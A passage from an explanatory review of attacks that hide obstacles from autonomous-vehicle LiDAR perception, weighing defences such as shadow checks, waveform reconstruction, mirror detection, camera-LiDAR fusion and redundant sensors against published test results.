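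The method finds obstacles better than it measures their size. Its boxes enclose just the clustered points, so their average overlap score with the labelled boxes was 0.33. The distance to the obstacle's nearest edge matters more for braking, and the average error in that distance was 1.8 m, with a standard deviation of 2.4 m. A car travelling at 60 km/h covers 1.8 m in about a tenth of a second, so a typical error would barely change the time available to brake, but some errors were several metres.

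Speed is a more serious problem. The program averaged 36.5 seconds per scene on a six-core desktop processor, about 365 times too long for a sensor that produces ten frames a second. A car at 50 km/h would travel half a kilometre before the result arrived. Clustering the empty cells and then the points takes most of that time. The researchers suggest a lighter version that locates obstacles from the shadows alone. They also suggest using the current version for offline analysis, which could include examining recordings after a crash.

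### How the shadow method fared in later tests

Cao and colleagues rebuilt the method and matched 92.9% of objects to shadows in unaltered KITTI scans, somewhat fewer than the original did. They then deleted every point on 40 pedestrians and 40 vehicles, as their attack would, and the method found none of them. The shadows remained, but there were no points between them and the sensor for the software to cluster. The method can therefore work only if the sensor still records part of the obstacle.

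*Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) also raised doubts about false alarms. The 2022 code was not public, so the paper tested a reimplementation on 7,481 clean KITTI scenes. This version raised a false alarm in 4,561 of them, or 61%, which would mean about six a second at ten frames a second. It often mistook naturally sparse background for shadows.

The original 11.9% is a percentage of obstacles and the 61% is a percentage of scenes, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference. If the 11.9% is out of all the obstacles found, the 2022 run produced about 1,400 false ones, and no more than 19% of its scenes could have contained any. The rest of the difference may come from differences between the two programs. Demetriou co-wrote both papers, so a basic misunderstanding of the method seems unlikely. More plausibly, the result depends heavily on settings such as the cell size,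 which developers have to adapt to the sensor's resolution.

### Looking for shadows without an object

After the shadow method failed against their attack, Cao and colleagues adapted it to look for shadows with no visible object to cast them. Their version, Fake Shadow Detection, calculates the shadow that each object found by Autoware's clustering should cast and subtracts these from the shadows in the scan. It raises an alarm if the remaining volume exceeds a threshold.

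This version caught 73 of 80 edited attack scans (91.2%) and raised false alarms on 14 of 80 clean ones (17.5%). At ten frames a second, that would mean between one and two false alarms a second, too many for a vehicle that brakes at each one. The researchers set the threshold from experiments with vehicles. Half of the attack scans involved pedestrians, but they did not report results for pedestrians separately.

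Fake Shadow Detection is also slow, because the software has to project every object's shadow. The same group therefore proposed azimuth-based detection, which searches for horizontal directions with no points. An ordinary shadow doesn't trigger this test, because the object that casts it has points in the same direction. Azimuth-based detection flagged every removal attack and almost no clean scenes. It was about 4,600 times as fast as the 2022 shadow method, although the two groups used different computers.

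The gap also shows the attack's direction and width, so a planner could treat that sector as unknown and rely on the rest of the scan.

### When an empty patch has another cause

A patch of road with no LiDAR points does not prove that an object is there. *Invisible but Detected* (Kobayashi, Nomoto et al., 2025) showed that a flat reflective sheet on the ground can create what looks like a shadow in the point cloud, with nothing standing in front of it. In physical tests, two detectors reported a car there in nearly every frame at some distances and in none at others.

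The error seems to come from the training data. KITTI's annotators labelled cars even when something hid them from the LiDAR. Of the 28,242 car labels that Kobayashi and colleagues examined, 332 contain no points and about 10% contain ten or fewer. A detector trained on such examples can learn to report a car from empty space alone. Versions of PointPillars trained on nuScenes or Lyft, where annotators label only objects with LiDAR points, did not do this. When the researchers relabelled KITTI by a similar rule, the attack became much less effective.

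This attack creates ghosts, but it also shows how the two shadow checks differ. The 2022 method would trace the empty patch back to the sensor, find no unexplained points and raise no alarm. Fake Shadow Detection might raise a false alarm if the patch were large enough, because no visible object accounts for it. Both predictions follow from how the checks work, but Kobayashi and colleagues tested neither.

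The BBValidator defence counts the points inside each detected box and discards the box if there are too few. It raises the bottom of the box slightly to avoid counting points from the road surface. With suitable settings, it removed the ghost car from all 111 attacked frames and barely changed average precision on ordinary KITTI scenes. But in tests that combined it with a camera, stricter settings sometimes made the LiDAR detector lose real cars even without an attack, though the camera still found them.

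BBValidator could therefore conflict with a defence against hiding. If an attack deletes most of a car's points but the detector still reports the car, a minimum point count may discard the correct detection, much as CARLO did. Autoware's optional object validator, which removes detected objects that have no obstacle points, poses the same risk to a lesser degree.

Rain leaves empty patches in a scan even without an attack. As Capraru and colleagues explain, a thin film of water reflects laser pulses away from the sensor like a mirror, so a wet road returns far fewer points than a dry one. The gaps look like real shadows. In their analysis, Shadow-Catcher accepted ghosts as genuine, and the 2022 hiding defence labelled ghosts as hidden objects. CARLO also becomes less reliable, because it needs points behind a ghost to show that beams have passed through it.

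They recommend defences that adapt to the weather. When the road returns few points, clustering should suffer less than shadow checks because it discards the ground anyway, but rain also reduces the number of points on obstacles.

### Recovering a reflection from the noise

Flooding scatters false points across a sector, so it may leave neither a usable cluster nor a clean gap. The sensor still receives the real reflection, but it turns only the strongest peak into a point, and that peak is usually a false pulse. In *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation*, published in April 2026, Yoshida, Sato and colleagues recover the weaker reflection from the full waveform, the record of received light over time.

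The method uses the fact that many modern sensors fire several lasers at once and measure each reflection with a separate receiver. The interfering beam is wider than the sensor, so all the receivers record the same false pulses at the same time. Real reflections arrive at different times because each laser hits a different part of the scene.

PULSAR-Net is a neural network trained to label each part of a waveform as background, a real reflection or interference. The software then erases the interference and calculates the distance from the highest remaining peak. A more obvious method is to average the waveforms recorded at the same moment and subtract the average from each one. This recovered at most 45% of the points in simulation, because it left some false pulses in place and weakened the real reflections.

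When at least four lasers fired together, PULSAR-Net placed 83% to 90% of the simulated points within half a metre of their true distance. With one laser at a time, the figure was 68% on nuScenes scenes and 73% on KITTI. Comparing receivers therefore helps considerably, but the network can also use differences within a single waveform, such as the unusual strength and regularity of the false pulses.

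Yoshida and colleagues then tested the network, which they had trained only on simulated attacks, on a physical sensor they had built with a manufacturer. Across 700 frames, flooding reduced the output of three detectors to almost nothing. After reconstruction, the best detector found 92% of the hidden vehicles in stationary scenes and 73% in driving scenes, where vehicles moved at up to about 30 km/h.

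The test required an overlap score of 0.4, which is more lenient than the 0.7 used in many studies but still enough to show that something was there. In the stationary scenes, all three detectors did at least as well after reconstruction as they had without an attack. The driving scenes had no attack-free recordings for comparison, so some of the missing 27% may be vehicles that the detector would have missed anyway.

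Unlike an alarm, reconstruction gives the vehicle an obstacle to brake for. It also runs fast enough, at almost 32 scans a second on a high-end graphics card. The main difficulty is getting the waveform, which sensors normally discard after finding the peak to save storage and bandwidth. A vehicle whose sensor outputs only points therefore can't adopt the method through an update to its driving software. Reconstruction also wouldn't help against an adversarial object, because the sensor has already measured every distance correctly.

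### Finding the mirror

Reflections from a mirror also come from the sensor's own pulses, so the waveform contains no foreign signal to remove. MirrorGuard, the defence by Bouferroum and colleagues, instead searches each scan for large flat surfaces that might be mirrors and examines the points that seem to lie behind them. An opaque board blocks the direct view, so those points must come from reflected light. They also tend to be dim, because the light weakens each time it hits the mirror.

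MirrorGuard confirms a ghost over several scans and then deletes its points. On nine real recordings, it removed 96.3% of the ghost points, and 98.3% of the points it deleted were reflections. It averaged 59 milliseconds per scan on an ordinary processor.

Bouferroum and colleagues explicitly exclude object hiding and weather effects from the scope of their work. Deleting the reflected points would not restore an obstacle that stands behind the mirror. But software that can locate the mirror could in principle mark the space behind it as unseen instead of free, and the planner could then slow down. This different use of the same geometry would need its own tests.

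### What each kind of hiding leaves behind

The table matches each kind of hiding to the evidence it can leave and to the tests of checks that use that evidence.

| Kind of hiding | Evidence left | Check that could use it | Tests against this kind of hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser removal of every point in a sector | Directions without points, and an empty area that no visible object explains | Azimuth-based detection, Fake Shadow Detection | Azimuth check on edited scans and real attacks; shadow check on edited scans only |
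| Laser displacement of points behind the obstacle | Any points left on the obstacle, and its shadow if the displaced points don't fill it | Clustering, 2022 shadow method | Shadow method only, with labels deleted instead of points moved |
| Flooding with laser pulses | Scattered points, and the real reflection in the full waveform | Noise detection, waveform reconstruction | Reconstruction on a physical sensor; noise detection untested |
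| Radio interference | Missing or displaced points, and sometimes impossible diagnostic readings | Azimuth-based detection if whole directions are empty, diagnostic monitoring | None |
| Adversarial or everyday object | The obstacle's points and its shadow | Clustering, 2022 shadow method | Shadow method only, with labels deleted |
| Mirror | A flat surface with points that seem to lie behind it | Mirror detection, as in MirrorGuard | None; tested only on ghosts |
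| False position estimate | The obstacle's points, slightly out of place | Clustering | None |

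## Do cameras, radar or more LiDARs find the hidden object?

Single-scan checks need some trace of the obstacle in the LiDAR data. A camera, a radar or a second LiDAR takes its own measurements, so it may detect an obstacle that the first LiDAR has missed in every frame. Unlike a temporal check, it needs no earlier sighting, because a single camera image can show that the road is blocked. Whether the vehicle then brakes depends on how its software combines the sensors' outputs.

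### Both sensors, or either one?

The simplest rules either require both sensors to report an object or accept a report from just one.

| Camera reports an object | LiDAR reports an object | Rule requiring both | Rule accepting either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Object | Object |
| Yes | No | No object | Object |
| No | Yes | No object | Object |
| No | No | No object | No object |

The second row includes both a pedestrian hidden from LiDAR but visible to the camera and a picture of a pedestrian on the back of a bus that the camera's detector mistakes for a person. The vehicle should brake for the real pedestrian and ignore the picture, but neither rule can tell them apart.

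Suppose an attack makes the LiDAR miss a pedestrian in 95% of frames, the camera misses the same pedestrian in 10%, and the misses are independent. The combined miss rates are:

accept either: 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5%

require both: 1 − (0.05 × 0.90) = 95.5%

Under the second rule, a vehicle with a working camera and the attacked LiDAR is slightly more likely to miss the pedestrian than a vehicle with the attacked LiDAR alone. But the second rule produces fewer false detections. If each sensor independently reports a nonexistent object in 5% of frames, the vehicle accepts a false detection in 9.75% of frames under the first rule and in at most 0.25% under the second.

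Requiring sensors to agree is therefore an attractive defence against ghosts. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) found that fusion resisted simple LiDAR ghosts because they didn't match the camera data, but the paper also introduced a way to create ghosts that do. The same rule would reject a pedestrian hidden from the LiDAR, even if the camera detected them, so resisting ghosts is no evidence that fusion protects against hiding attacks.

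Many researchers nevertheless recommend fusion as a general remedy. In *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and found that most concerned a single sensor. They count 16 that propose a multi-sensor defence, and say that such proposals often lack evidence that fusion would stop the attack in question.

### Three fusion systems without the LiDAR points

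In *You Can't See Me*, Cao and colleagues tested three camera-LiDAR fusion systems after deleting LiDAR points around the same 200 KITTI pedestrians and vehicles as in their LiDAR-only tests. The table shows how many of these objects each system detected at its default overlap threshold.

| Object and deleted sector | Frustum-ConvNet | AVOD | Autoware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, none | 73% | 80% | 63% |
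| Pedestrian, 2° | 34% | 36% | 41% |
| Pedestrian, 4° | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Pedestrian, 8° (all points) | 4% | 3% | 0% |
| Vehicle, none | 72% | 82% | 44% |
| Vehicle, 6° | 37% | 43% | 15% |
| Vehicle, 15° | 8% | 6% | 1% |
| Vehicle, 24° (all points) | 6% | 8% | 0% |

A 4-degree sector was enough to hide nearly all the pedestrians from all three systems, even though deleting every point on them takes a sector twice as wide. The attack changed only the LiDAR data, so the pedestrians still appeared in the camera images.

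Autoware failed because it confirms an obstacle only if the camera and LiDAR detections overlap by at least half. Deleting some of a pedestrian's LiDAR points can push the overlap below half even when both sensors still detect the pedestrian. If the remaining points cover only 40% of the pedestrian's width, the LiDAR box shrinks to match, and its overlap with a full-width camera box can't exceed 40%. If all the points are deleted, there is no LiDAR box to compare. Cao and colleagues tried overlap requirements from 10% to 90%, and Autoware confirmed no fully removed object under any of them.

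The other two systems have no such rule, but they also depend on LiDAR. If an attack removes the LiDAR points from the wedge of space that Frustum-ConvNet examines, the system can still propose a pedestrian from the camera image, but it no longer has the points it uses to place the 3D box.

Some of these misses were detections with badly placed boxes. When Cao and colleagues averaged the results over overlap thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, Frustum-ConvNet detected 29% of vehicles whose points had all been deleted, compared with 6% at its strict default threshold of 0.7. A planner might have braked for some of those rough detections. But the average for pedestrians was 11%, and AVOD's averages were lower for both.

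### Can newer fusion models rely on the camera?

Frustum-ConvNet and AVOD are older designs. Newer fusion models learn how to combine camera and LiDAR data, so in principle they can use the camera when the LiDAR data are missing. Whether they do depends on their design and training.

*Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) tested whether cameras can make up for missing LiDAR data by giving each object a 50% chance of losing all its LiDAR points. The fusion models' performance fell by about half, as did that of detectors without a camera, so the cameras recovered few of the objects that LiDAR had lost. When the benchmark deleted all the LiDAR data, the fusion models detected nothing.

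*BEVFusion* (2022) tried to correct this by supplementing the LiDAR stream with a camera stream and training on scans in which some objects had no points. The paper reports that the camera then largely made up for the missing points. Similar training helped another model, TransFusion, much less, and its camera added only 2.6 percentage points to mean average precision. The paper suggests that objects without LiDAR points gave TransFusion misleading training examples. Training on missing data may therefore help only when the design lets the camera find an object by itself.

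In *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025), a BEVFusion model scored 67.9 on clean data, 50.3 in a test labelled as a 50% loss of objects' LiDAR points, and 12.4 with no LiDAR data. The 50.3 score is hard to interpret without knowing how many objects lost their points. If half of them did, a fall of about a quarter means that the camera recovered many of them. But in the 2022 *BEVFusion* test, half of the objects in half of the frames lost their points, which is a quarter of objects overall. If the 2025 test worked the same way, the camera recovered very few. The 2025 paper proposes weighting each sensor by its estimated reliability, so that the model relies more on the camera when LiDAR fails.

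In *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025) randomly deleted LiDAR points across whole scans to imitate fog or heavy rain, but left the camera images intact. They tested a BEVFusion model trained on clean data. The table shows its mean average precision on nuScenes, out of 100.

| LiDAR points deleted | LiDAR only | Camera and LiDAR |
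|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64.7 | 68.5 |
| 60% | 56.9 | 64.0 |
| 80% | 48.1 | 59.1 |
| 90% | 34.1 | 50.1 |

Adding the camera raised the score by about 4 points when the LiDAR data were complete and by 16 when 90% were missing. With 90% missing, fusion also did much better than the camera alone, which scored 35.6. In one example, the LiDAR-only version missed an object until it came closer five frames later, while the fused version detected it immediately.

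The camera-only score shows that images alone contain enough information to detect many objects. The earlier score of 12.4 may be low because the fusion model always had LiDAR data in training and may not have learned to detect objects without it. The comparison is approximate, because two different designs are called BEVFusion and the studies may not have used the same one.

Randomly dropping LiDAR points is a milder test than a removal attack. After a random 90% loss, a car with 500 points keeps about 50, which is enough for some detectors to recognise it. A laser attack can delete nearly every point on one car and leave the rest of the scan intact. A model that weights the LiDAR by its overall quality might therefore still rely on it in the direction where it has failed.

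Zhang and colleagues' *ATLAS* benchmark comes closer to such an attack. Its camera-LiDAR model, LoGoNet, missed the target about as often as single-frame detectors without a camera.

### One object that both sensors miss

Even a rule that accepts a detection from either sensor fails if neither detects the obstacle. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), Cao, Wang and colleagues tried to cause this failure with a single physical object. A sticker changes what a camera records but hardly affects LiDAR, and laser attacks on LiDAR had not been shown to fool camera detectors. An object's shape affects both the LiDAR points and the camera pixels, so they searched for shapes that lowered both detectors' confidence at once.

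An attack counted as a success only if both detectors missed the object, so no rule for combining their two lists of detections could have recovered it. This criterion is stricter than testing one particular fusion rule, which might drop the object even if one sensor had detected it.

They reshaped a traffic cone, a bench and a child's toy car to evade detection, then tested them against several pairings of camera and LiDAR detectors from Apollo and Autoware. They inserted each one into 100 KITTI scenes, 7 m ahead of the vehicle. The cone and the bench evaded both detectors in every scene, and the toy car did so in 91% to 97% of scenes. The detectors found the ordinary versions in all of these scenes. Random shape changes of similar average size hid the cone in only 8% of scenes, so an irregular shape alone doesn't explain the result.

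Toy cars designed for one pairing still worked on the others in about 75% of attempts. An attacker who doesn't know the exact software might therefore have a reasonable chance of success, at least against these related models.

The physical evidence for defeating both sensors at once is limited. The full-size road test covered only LiDAR. To test both, Cao, Wang and colleagues built a small-scale road and placed a printed cone at 20 positions, equivalent to about 3 to 3.5 m from the sensors at full size. Both detectors missed it at 18 positions, while at least one detected an ordinary cone at 19. When they used an older LiDAR detector that they had not designed the cone to fool, both detectors missed it at 17. That pair also missed the ordinary cone at 4 of the 20 positions, so not all 17 misses are due to the design.

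The researchers tested several defences that add no sensors. The most effective defence smoothed the camera and LiDAR data before detection, which cut the attack's success rate for the cone from 100% to 66% without reducing detection of ordinary cones. Retraining the camera detector on adversarial benches cut the rate for the bench to 69%. A more demanding form of training that generates new attacks as the detector learns cut it only to 95%, possibly because the researchers had to simplify the training to save computing time. They could not retrain Apollo's detectors because Baidu had not released the training data.

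Even in the best of these results, the object stays hidden in two out of three attempts. The attacks were not adapted to the smoothing, and Cao, Wang and colleagues warn that adaptive attackers are known to bypass defences of this kind.

They think more cameras and LiDARs at different positions might help, because one shape would have to fool detectors from several angles. Radar might help too. But they argue that neither would remove the underlying weakness, since shape also affects radar reflections and the best radar detectors are also neural networks. *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* cites this argument as a reason to search for the object's LiDAR shadow, since that search doesn't depend on a neural network recognising the object.

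All the fusion systems in the 2021 study used fixed rules. The researchers left learned fusion to future work, so the study's success rates may not apply to models such as BEVFusion.

### A second and third LiDAR

An extra LiDAR can replace missing measurements because it records the same kind of data. Autoware merges the point clouds from all its LiDARs before detection. If an attack deletes a car's points from one cloud, the car's points from another LiDAR remain in the merged cloud.

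Lee, Flinchbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Redundant LiDAR Sensors on Object Hiding Attacks*, tested whether extra LiDARs reveal the hidden object, using Autoware in a simulated district of Tokyo. They recorded 3,115 scenes with one, two and three virtual LiDARs. Every setup had a LiDAR at the centre of the roof. The two-LiDAR setup added one about 7 cm above or below it, and the three-LiDAR setup added one on each side, 55 cm from the centre. They edited the recordings to imitate the Object Removal Attack, which moves the obstacle's points behind it, and the Physical Removal Attack, which deletes them.

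The attack targeted only the central LiDAR in every case. The table shows how much the extra sensors reduced the attack success rate for vehicles at the strongest setting, compared with a single LiDAR.

| Attack | Two LiDARs | Three LiDARs |
|---|---|---|
| Object Removal Attack, up to 400 points moved | about 75% | about 83% |
| Physical Removal Attack, 40° sector | about 65% | about 83% |

The success rate here is the share of vehicles that Autoware's CenterPoint detector found without the attack but missed with it, at an overlap threshold of 0.7. An 83% reduction means the attack still worked about a sixth as often as it had against one LiDAR.

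Recall suggests an even larger benefit. Under the strongest Object Removal Attack, it fell to about 30% with one LiDAR but stayed above 99% with two or three. These figures are hard to reconcile with the table's reductions of 75% to 83%. If recall stayed above 99%, the attack hid at most about 1% of the vehicles. The table's reductions would then imply that it hid only about 4% to 6% with one LiDAR, which doesn't fit a recall of 30%. The extra sensors clearly helped, but it is uncertain by how much.

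The study can't show whether they would also protect pedestrians. With one LiDAR, the detector found fewer than 5% of pedestrians even without an attack, which Lee and colleagues attribute mainly to differences between the simulation and the detector's training data. They also report large reductions in attack success for pedestrians, but these are based on the few that the detector could find without an attack.

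The most important assumption is that the attacker reaches only one sensor. Lee and colleagues found no published attack on several LiDARs at once, and say that an attacker would need equipment aimed at every LiDAR with a view of the target. This argument is less convincing for the two-sensor version, because the interfering beam is wider than the sensor and light aimed at one LiDAR could also reach the other, 7 cm away. They acknowledge that the stacked arrangement is unrealistic and chose it to get almost complete overlap.

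On a real vehicle, extra LiDARs often cover the front, sides or rear, so only some directions have a second view. Even in those directions, more sensors may not help against an adversarial object. Each LiDAR measures the object's shape correctly, and merging their point clouds gives the detector a denser version of a shape designed to evade detection. Lee and colleagues tested only attacks that change the measurements, so their results don't cover this case.

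Merging also discards disagreements between LiDARs that could serve as a warning. If one LiDAR records a car and another records nothing in the same place, software could flag the difference before combining the two point clouds. Lee and colleagues point out this possibility but did not test it as an alarm.

### Radar and other vehicles

Radar measures distance and relative speed with radio waves. It works better than cameras or LiDAR in fog and rain, but has lower resolution. Laser interference aimed at a LiDAR should not affect radar measurements, so a vehicle that treats a radar detection alone as enough evidence of an obstacle could still brake.

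Attackers can target radar too. Khan, Islam and Hasan describe work by Hunt and others in which false radio signals made real vehicles vanish from radar data. They also cite Zhu and others (not the *AE-Morpher* team), who used physical objects to interfere with camera, LiDAR and radar together and get past the checks between them. These results don't measure how often a working radar would find an obstacle hidden only from LiDAR. Cao, Wang and colleagues left radar to future work. They caution against relying on a separate emergency braking system, citing a study in which the systems in popular cars failed to prevent 60% of crashes.

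Another vehicle can view the scene from a different place. A laser aimed at one car may not affect a second, and a mirror hides an obstacle only from certain positions. *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* assumes that an adversarial object also works only from some distances and angles. If so, a car approaching from the other direction could detect the object and send a warning.

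Shared data can also omit the obstacle, either because the sender missed it or because a dishonest sender deleted it. Khan, Islam and Hasan list fabricated shared data among the attacks that can make a vehicle misdetect obstacles. The effect depends on how the receiving vehicle fuses the shared data with its own. If it uses messages only to add obstacles, an omission leaves it no worse off, although a dishonest sender could still add ghost obstacles. If the receiving vehicle requires the other vehicle to confirm each obstacle, an omission could make it discard a pedestrian that its own sensors had detected.
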